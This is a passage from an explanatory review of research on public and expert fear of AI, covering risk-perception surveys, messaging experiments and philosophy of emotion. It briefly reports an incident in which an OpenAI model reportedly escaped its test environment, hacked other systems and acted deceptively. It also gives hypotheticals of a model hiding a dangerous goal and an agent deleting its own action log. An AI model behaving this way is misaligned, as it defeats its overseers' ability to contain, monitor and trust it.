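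Likelihood was almost unrelated to the overall rating, with a correlation of .05, so participants did not generally think a future more likely because they disliked it more. This is some evidence against the idea that dread generally inflates people's estimates of what AI will do, although dread could still do so for particular harms or people.

Those weights describe differences between statements. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) averaged each person's ratings to see how people differ from one another, and added a sample of 119 academic AI researchers. Risk counted for about half as much as benefit among the public (weights of −.361 for risk and +.703 for benefit) and about a third as much among the researchers (−.195 and +.623). A researcher who saw more risk than her colleagues was usually only a little more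 negative about AI overall.

Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make risk matter less to researchers, but they did not test this. Their sample was also narrow. They recruited through their own contacts and by emailing authors and conference speakers, and most of the researchers worked in Germany. Eleven of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 researchers rated each one.

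| Within ten years, AI... | Who rated it | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | Public | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| | Researchers | +60 | −11 | +55 | +50 |
| destroys many jobs | Public | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| | Researchers | +57 | +46 | +13 | +3 |
| destroys humanity | Public | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| | Researchers | −76 | +31 | −76 | −81 |
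| Average of all 71 statements | Public | +13 | +35 | −5 | −20 |
| | Researchers | +25 | +19 | +15 | −4 |

Job losses are an example of a disagreement about how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Both the public and the researchers thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they rated the risk nearly the same. But the public saw this as bad, while the researchers were roughly neutral, perhaps because they thought of tedious work disappearing or because few of them expected to lose their own jobs.

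The researchers thought human extinction was much less likely than the public did, but rated it much worse. The public rated it −43 overall, less negative than their ratings for AI reducing people's need for relationships (−49) or criminals misusing AI (−66), even though they were told to assume that the development came true. Hardly anyone would rank these outcomes that way if they compared them side by side. Participants probably reacted quickly to each statement, and their doubts about whether AI could destroy humanity may have softened their view of how bad that would be.

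### Does this show an affect heuristic?

People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −.64 among the public and −.30 among the researchers. We would expect this if people used an affect heuristic, judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about AI. Brauner and colleagues (2024) describe the link as a cognitive bias. Their evidence is consistent with an affect heuristic but doesn't show that people used one, because the same pattern could arise without it.

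A nurse who has watched an AI system misread patients' notes has good reason to think AI is both more dangerous and less useful than its makers say. Her ratings of danger and usefulness would be linked because the same fault affects both. Some of the statements also describe things that are both dangerous and useless for most people, such as criminals misusing AI. A different list, with more developments that are both powerful and dangerous, might have produced a weaker link across statements.

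Brauner and colleagues did not measure feeling separately. The closest measure in their survey is the overall rating from negative to positive, which a person could reach by careful thought or by gut reaction. They acknowledge that ratings of such brief scenarios capture affective reactions more than careful weighing, and that they did not study the motives behind the ratings.

### What AI anxiety scales measure

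Some psychologists measure fear of AI directly, with questionnaires about how anxious different aspects of it make people. In a study in Turkey that Brauner and colleagues cite, Kaya and colleagues found that people had more negative attitudes towards AI if they scored higher on anxiety about learning to use it or on anxiety about "AI configuration", roughly unease about humanlike machines.

An anxiety score can therefore combine different feelings. An accountant may be anxious because she can't work the new AI software and fears looking foolish in front of younger colleagues. Her anxiety has little to do with whether she thinks AI will cause a disaster. To find out whether fear goes with higher estimates of risk, researchers would have to ask about the same harm in both cases, such as by comparing fear of job loss with estimates of job loss.

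Sindermann and colleagues, whose study Brauner and colleagues summarise, found that fear of AI was linked to neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotion, among both Chinese and German participants. So a scale of AI fear may partly measure how anxious someone is about most things. An anxious person's estimate may still be right, but her fear is weaker evidence that she has noticed something alarming about AI.

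### Specialists compared with the public

Specialists generally expect more good from AI than the public does. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over the following two decades, against 17% of the public (The Next Web, 2026). A lack of worry about the worst outcomes among people who know technology doesn't explain this difference. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same share as among Americans in general.

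Part of the gap comes from what each group expects to happen. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, the public thought it fairly likely that AI would make people lonely (+26) and escape human control (+18), while the academic researchers thought both unlikely (−22 and −24). The researchers were also much more confident than the public that AI would improve people's health. Whatever their temperament, people who expect better health and no loss of control have reason to feel more hopeful about AI.

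To compare feelings more directly, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 American adults to rate their fear of AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "terrified", and to rate their hope in the same way. According to the paper's text, hope exceeded fear by 0.8 points on average. The printed formula subtracts hope from fear, which would mean fear was slightly higher, but the formula is probably a mistake. Either way, the average ratings were close, much like the equal numbers of scared and hopeful people in YouGov's poll.

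To study specialists and other influential people, the researchers used magazine interviews with the 100 people on Time's 2023 list of leading figures in AI. These figures most often raised job losses and poor working conditions, and job losses were also the public's most common theme. Members of the public also worried about misinformation and losing control of AI, while the influential figures talked more about privacy, regulation and innovation. But the researchers inferred these figures' views from the interviews and never had them rate their own fear or hope, and chief executives have good reason to choose their words carefully in published interviews. The study can therefore compare the topics each group raised, but not how afraid each group was.

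### Familiarity as a rival explanation

Even if specialists feel the same way about AI, they might disagree about its risks because only some of them have studied the arguments for AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe from AI, but the survey results concern agreement with statements, not probabilities.) Field asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

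Participants who knew more about AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

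Even this small link may not mean that learning the arguments worries people. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 and academics 3.3 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

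Field also had participants read one of four passages, including an emotionally vivid account of the near future and a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence that vivid writing does not change experts' opinions, since only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage.

The kind of knowledge also seems to matter. In the German survey, people who reported a better understanding of AI tended to see slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −.18). Field's more worried participants, by contrast, knew more about safety research but slightly less about standard machine learning. People learn how often AI works by using it every day, and how it might fail by reading safety research. Either kind of knowledge could leave someone calm or frightened, and Field did not measure how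 participants felt.

### Why correlations can't settle what fear does

Suppose a pollster finds that 30 of 40 frightened people expect AI to cause mass unemployment, compared with 15 of 60 calm people. A film may have frightened the 40, and their fear then raised their estimates. Or people may have read an economic forecast, concluded that unemployment was likely, and then become frightened. The pollster would get the same numbers either way. Calming people down should lower their estimates in the first case but not in the second, where the fear came from a belief they had already formed.

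Something else may also cause both the fear and the estimate. For example, a person who trusts AI companies may feel calm and expect few accidents. In a 2023 American survey, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Losing a job to automation could similarly make someone both afraid of AI and more confident that others will lose their jobs.

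Surveying the same people several times would let researchers see whether fear or the estimate changed first. But even if fear changed first, the fear may not have caused the change in the estimate. A shocking news story might change someone's feelings within minutes and her estimate only after she had thought about it. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feelings are stronger evidence, provided they don't also give one group more information about AI.

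Fear may also lower people's estimates of risk. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes "pessimism aversion", a tendency to dismiss or avoid dark scenarios because they are unpleasant to think about. He bases this mostly on his conversations with people in technology and politics. It is hard to test, because people who avoid a frightening thought may not report any fear. A pollster would record them as calm people who think the risk is low, just as they would record people who had studied the evidence and found it reassuring.

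## What do frightening or hopeful messages about AI do to an audience?

Experiments can show more than polls about how fear affects estimates of AI risk, because experimenters can give people a frightening or a hopeful message at random and compare their answers afterwards. The effect of the emotion is still hard to separate from the effect of the information in the message. Campaigners ran or paid for several of the experiments on AI, mostly to find out which messages work.

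### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by frightening them, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* names Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, as the theory that researchers now use most. According to this model, people who see a frightening message judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. They also judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

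People who see a serious threat and a workable response try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who see no workable response to the threat try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists ways they do this, such as avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message.

Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports this. Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues pooled 248 samples with over 27,000 people and found that fear appeals generally work. She said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire", according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). That counts against the model's prediction that frightened people who feel helpless will turn away. But *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*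 summarises a review in which Ruiter and colleagues concluded that people protect their health more when a message convinces them they can do something effective than when it frightens them.

Fear appeals also seem to change attitudes more than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

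Individuals can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe the way smokers can protect themselves by quitting, so their sense of efficacy has to come from believing that governments or companies could prevent one. If the model is right, frightening articles about AI should lead to action mainly among readers who think regulation would work.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

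The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, and the hopeful one raised it the least. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Roniger's analysis suggests fear was the main reason for the increase. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

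All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more. The hopeful article may have made up for being less frightening because readers found it more credible and came away more confident that regulation would work. This fits the theory of fear appeals, though the confidence could have come from the article's information about efforts to reduce the risk rather than from hope.

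The fearful article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid tended to support a pause more, while those who felt more hopeful tended to support it less. Hopeful readers may see less need for a pause if they think other people are already solving the problem. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

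Roniger tested only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. She randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions readers felt, so her evidence about felt emotions is correlational. She also warns that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

### One victim or many

People often respond more strongly to one victim than to a statistic. Similarly, they offered hardly more to save four pictured pandas than to save one. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of whether people also respond more strongly to individual victims when the harm comes from AI. The researchers wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that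 used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story each, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

Every story increased concern, and the stories about individuals increased it more. Readers rated those stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for most of the difference, while whether the risk felt controllable accounted for almost none.

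One figure caption contradicts this by describing the stories about individuals as less vivid, but the caption is probably wrong. Ward and colleagues coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and found a negative effect on concern through vividness (−0.04). If vivid stories raise concern, a negative effect means that the statistical stories were less vivid, as the text reports. The caption codes the two versions as 0 and 1, but statistical victims still have the higher number, so the direction is the same. The caption could be right only if vividness made people less concerned, which would contradict the study's main conclusion.

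The effect was also small. Concern was 0.06 points lower after a statistical story about many victims than after a story about one. The researchers did not vary vividness separately from the type of victim.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. If the critics are right, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

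*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the effects of messages about AI on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

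The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI was capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on views of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and those below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

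| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
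| How significant would they be? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the critics' prediction. The exception, in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Even if that change were real, it might not be distraction, because someone who has just read about human extinction may rate a biased hiring system as less significant by comparison while worrying about it as much as before.

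These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make individual readers care less about present harms. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could be more concerned about everything at once, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

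Swoboda and colleagues find largely unsupported the political version of the claim, that discussion of existential risk draws attention away from immediate AI harms. They argue that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases has risen. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because attention to immediate harms might have risen even more if nobody had talked about extinction.

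### Asking the same audience twice

Some studies question people before and after a message, without a control group. Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch participants an article or a video about existential risk from AI, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Videos raised estimates more than articles did. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

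The message probably had some effect in both studies. But people who have just watched a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and Wilson relied on participants' own reports of how much they had changed. Neither result shows that the change lasts.

The same problems affect a study of a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

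That makes the change sound larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers don't measure how likely they thought a catastrophe would be once people try to prevent it.

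The audience was also far from typical. About 180 people chose to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and the results cover about half of them. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not include the assumption about companies. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and say that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. They had no control group, such as people who attended a different talk about AI.

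People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one attendee who had never heard the arguments.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

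Newcomers may have learned the most, since experts had presumably already taken these arguments into account, or they may have been the easiest to impress. The data fit both explanations. Confidence also rose, especially among newcomers, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker who is wrong can also make people more confident.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The second result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after. Readers did not change their overall view of whether AI would replace human workers, and the evidence on whether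 they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The articles therefore did not make every AI risk look worse, as they might have if readers had judged all the risks by a single negative feeling.

In the main part of the same study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI systems, some of which used humanlike language, such as describing how models "think". Hou and colleagues found that this wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, at least in one sitting. If other loaded language works the same way, replacing it with neutral terms will do little to change what an audience believes.

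### The case for concrete harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. It gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic. And they engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover.

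In a test of this, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Jain's poll also fits the argument, since most voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction did not treat it as a priority.

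But this kind of test only ranks messages against each other. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 14% after a message about extinction and 18% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it had persuaded four people in every hundred. The ranking could look the same if neither message had persuaded anyone, because people may pick the message about whatever already worries them. Participants in the team's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which suggests that concern about jobs doesn't always become political.

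The other experiments don't support the claim that people generally reject messages about extinction. Roniger's frightening article and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines both raised perceived existential risk on average. But people in an experiment have agreed to read what they are given, so these experiments wouldn't detect whether people avoid such messages at home, for example by scrolling past a headline.

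The idea that personal experience matters has better support. In the 2026 experiment *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, 170 Americans read about either social networks where AI agents talk only to each other or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the AI-only networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, and heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect. Heavy users may have found it easier to imagine what such agents could do. Because the control article was also about AI, it may have reassured its readers and widened the gap.

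"Concrete" can mean that a harm is easy to picture, that it is happening now, or that it could happen to the reader, and these don't always go together. In Ward's study, the most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was vivid but hypothetical, while the other stories came from news reports. So a catastrophe can worry people before it happens if a story makes it easy to imagine.

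Describing a real incident may also make warnings more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where participants used dials to react to a script as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

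Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the incident. The effect also may not have been emotional. Many participants were horrified, but they had also learned that a model had really done something they had thought of as science fiction, which, unlike a frightening soundtrack, is a reason to change one's mind.

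The focus groups also support part of the case for emphasising concrete harms. Participants favoured policies such as incident reporting and a "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to mention extinction to win support for rules that would reduce the risk of it. Participants doubted a hopeful script that promised the technology would bring dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy. Roniger's readers had found hope credible, but that hope was about people's ability to manage the risks.

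### Persuasion and accuracy

An informal survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young suggests that an argument's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its quality. In its main round, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that the genuine arguments raised estimates by an average of only about 1.3 percentage points. Overall, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it.

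One of the eleven was a dummy argument, which was simply that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it was among the worst at raising estimates. In an earlier round, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. So whether an argument raises or lowers people's estimates may depend on what they read next to it.

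Of the arguments tested, an appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate. The median participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts had good reason to lower her estimate. That may be the right response to the information, though a campaigner would count it as a failure.

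Studies of persuasion usually measure how much a message changes people's views, not whether those views become more accurate. Suppose a film raises its viewers' average estimate of the chance of human extinction from 5% to 15%. The film has made them less accurate if the evidence supports an estimate of 2%, and more accurate if it supports 30%, but the experiment would produce the same numbers either way. The same limit applies to studies of articles that calm people down. Knowing that a message frightens people also does not show whether fear of AI is fitting.

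Some researchers treat a higher estimate of the risk as success. Georgiadis counted a message as effective when a participant's estimate went up, and as having no effect when it went down. One reader of the summary objected that success should not mean giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out". The Existential Risk Observatory replied that people can handle such emotions and have a right to know about the risk. That is a reasonable defence of informing people, but it assumes the message is accurate. Ward and colleagues take no position on whether more concern is good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power.

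Researchers could test whether a message makes people's estimates more accurate by asking about things they can check later, such as how many serious AI incidents a regulator will record in the next year. A message that informs people should lower estimates that were too high and raise those that were too low, while one that only frightens them would tend to raise both. None of these experiments included such a test. Even if a message passed it, better forecasts of next year's incidents would be only indirect evidence that people had become better at judging the risk of extinction.

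## Can fear of AI be a reasonable response?

Experiments on messages can't show whether anyone is right to be afraid of AI. Philosophers of emotion have asked when it is right to be afraid, mostly using examples such as snakes and tigers. Their answers also apply to AI, though less straightforwardly.

### Fear and danger

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it represents its object correctly. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so fear of a snake is fitting only if the snake can hurt someone. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) adopts a common analysis of danger as a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something valued. If harm is practically impossible, reassurance is more fitting than fear. If the harm has already happened, sadness is more fitting. If it is certain to happen, Blatter suggests dread or despair, but admits this is more controversial.

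On this analysis, people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe should also disagree about which emotion is fitting. An essay in New Humanist (2025) collects some estimates. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. If he is right, people can feel reassured about extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, which would make fear fitting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, believes that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone. If he is right, fear is fitting while people can still choose not to build it, and despair afterwards. Each of the three would have to defend his estimate to show that his emotion is fitting.

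The analysis also leaves open how strong fear should be. A man who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an AI system will cost him a week's pay has some reason for fear, but not for strong fear. Presumably fear should grow with both the probability and the severity of the harm. Nobody has a formula for this, and the experiments on kisses and pandas suggest that people's actual feelings don't follow either probability or severity very closely.

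It is also unclear whose probability counts. Blatter imagines an investor whose broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, just before the investor's phone dies. He panics, which seems reasonable. But his money is already either lost or safe, so in one sense there is no longer any chance of losing it. Engineers may be in a similar position when they fear that an AI model they have just finished training has learned to hide a dangerous goal, because whether it has is already settled.

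If whether fear is fitting depends on how likely the engineers think the harm is, every sincere fear is fitting, including groundless ones. If it depends on how likely their evidence makes the harm, fitting fear is the same as justified fear. Blatter responds by no longer defining justified fear as fear that a person has reason to think fitting, and starts from justification instead. On this view, fear of AI can be reasonable while the evidence leaves the question open, even if the facts are already settled.

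### Fitting, justified and useful

Fear is justified, or warranted, if a person has good reason to think there is danger, and useful if it does some good. A fear can be fitting, justified or useful without being either of the others.

| Case | Fitting? | Justified? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable newspaper reports that an AI toy gives children dangerous advice. A mother takes it away from her son, who is miserable. The paper had named the wrong toy. | No | Yes | No |
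| A man avoids his bank's AI adviser because of a bad dream. The adviser has a fault that loses customers their savings. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A power station operator sees the AI control system failing and freezes in terror. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nurses believe a silly rumour that a new AI tool leaks patients' records. They change their passwords, which happens to stop a thief. | No | No | Yes |

People who argue about AI often confuse whether fear of it is warranted with whether that fear has good effects. Fear of AI might paralyse people or help companies sell their products, but neither would show that AI is safe. Fear might also help get a good law passed even if it isn't warranted.

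Fear can persist in someone who knows it is unfitting. In *Emotion* (2022), the philosopher Charlie Kurth describes how some visitors to a glass platform 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon are terrified although they know it is perfectly safe. A passenger in a driverless taxi might likewise be afraid even after reading that such taxis have fewer accidents than human drivers.

### Whether fear can reveal a danger

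Díaz and Tappolet argue in *Reasons for Fear* that fear may be how a person first becomes aware of a danger. On their view, a woman facing a tiger can be afraid simply because it is about to attack. Philosophers who hold the "reactive" theory think she must already have registered, without emotion, that the tiger is dangerous, and that her fear is a response to that. If they are right, a person who never felt fear could know just as much about danger as anyone else. Díaz and Tappolet's evidence is largely about language, including how people explain their fears in ordinary speech, and the way people talk about fear may not match how it works.

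Suppose an engineer sees that an AI agent seems to have deleted the log of its own actions, and she feels afraid before she has thought about why. If Díaz and Tappolet are right, her fear may have alerted her to a danger she hadn't yet recognised. But the evidence she can show her colleagues is the missing log. If someone later finds that a routine clean-up deleted it, her fear gives her no further reason to worry. People who fear AI systems that don't exist yet have no log to check, so it is much harder for them to find out whether the danger is real.

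### What moral emotions add to a death count

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that people learn about more than danger from their emotions. She starts from Paul Slovic's finding that the public and experts gave similar estimates of how many people various activities kill each year, but disagreed about how risky the activities were. They disagreed because the public, as in the surveys on dread, also considered such things as choice and fairness. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Roeser writes that moral philosophers say a bare cost-benefit analysis leaves out these same considerations.

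Two trials of driverless cars might each be expected to kill two people. In the first, the passengers are volunteers who know the danger and will share in the profits. In the second, the company tests its cars at night in a poor district without telling the residents. Most people would feel indignant about the second trial, even though the expected deaths are equal. On Roeser's view, their indignation helps them recognise that nobody asked the residents for consent. Compassion draws attention to the unfair split of risks and benefits, and an engineer who feels responsible may notice that the company has been negligent.

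Roeser can say this because she holds that an emotion is both a feeling and a judgement. Guilt, for example, involves a pang and the belief that one has done wrong. She also relies on evidence from Antonio Damasio's patients, who gambled recklessly and became rude. They still knew in the abstract that lying and stealing were wrong, but could no longer make moral judgements in particular situations.

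Her theory supports indignation and compassion better than it supports fear. She calls fear ambiguous because it is often about facts, which people can get wrong, as many who fear flying do. But she doesn't dismiss it as ignorance. She cites a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, presumably because they knew more about it.

Roeser also thinks a single catastrophe can be morally worse than a steady series of small harms with the same expected toll. Engineers can learn from each traffic accident, but a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun. The same difference exists between an AI system that sometimes gives bad medical advice and one that people can no longer control. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but someone could reach it by argument, without feeling any emotion.

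### Discussing emotions without obeying them

Roeser describes two ways governments mishandle public emotion about technology. In what she calls the technocratic pitfall, officials ignore the emotion and follow the experts' numbers. In the populist pitfall, they treat it as beyond discussion and give in to it. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she illustrates the populist pitfall with Germany's decision to end its nuclear energy programme after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which she says the government made without any public debate.

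*An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (Roeser and Pesch, 2016) describes a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide underground. In the town of Barendrecht, two ministers sat on a stage and told residents that their views hardly mattered because the decision had already been made. The audience was furious, and the government eventually dropped the plan. It then proposed the province of Groningen instead, but people there objected too, and politicians gave up before any real debate had started. Roeser thinks officials in both places assumed that nobody could reason with emotional people.

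Roeser and Pesch propose an eight-part procedure. Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to choose which housing benefit claims to investigate for fraud.

1. Officials listen as well as inform, instead of just presenting the system's error rate.
2. Everyone sits at round tables, with no experts on a stage.
3. The discussion covers values, such as privacy and fairness, along with the technical evidence.
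4. People talk openly about their emotions, including distrust of the city.
5. When someone is upset, the moderator asks questions such as "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?"
6. Residents answer and correct each other, while experts supply facts when these would help.
7. Officials treat residents as people who know things that the experts don't.
8. The city explains at the start what it will do with residents' views, and the outcome is genuinely open.

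One resident might be afraid that the system reads everyone's private messages. If it doesn't, an expert can tell him so. Another might be angry because she once lost her benefits for two months through a clerical error and nobody could tell her why. A lower error rate would not address her complaint, but a right to a quick appeal to a human official might. Roeser and Pesch say that when an emotion persists in the face of scientific evidence, it may be about something other than the science. The moderator's questions are a way to find out whether the nervous passenger in the driverless taxi is like the visitors to the Grand Canyon or is worried that nobody would be held responsible for a crash.

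Roeser and Pesch expect the procedure to produce morally better decisions that people are more willing to accept. That is plausible, but they report no trial of the procedure. It also works best when the people who could be harmed can attend the meeting. Most of the people affected by a decision about whether to build superintelligence would live elsewhere, and many would not yet be born.

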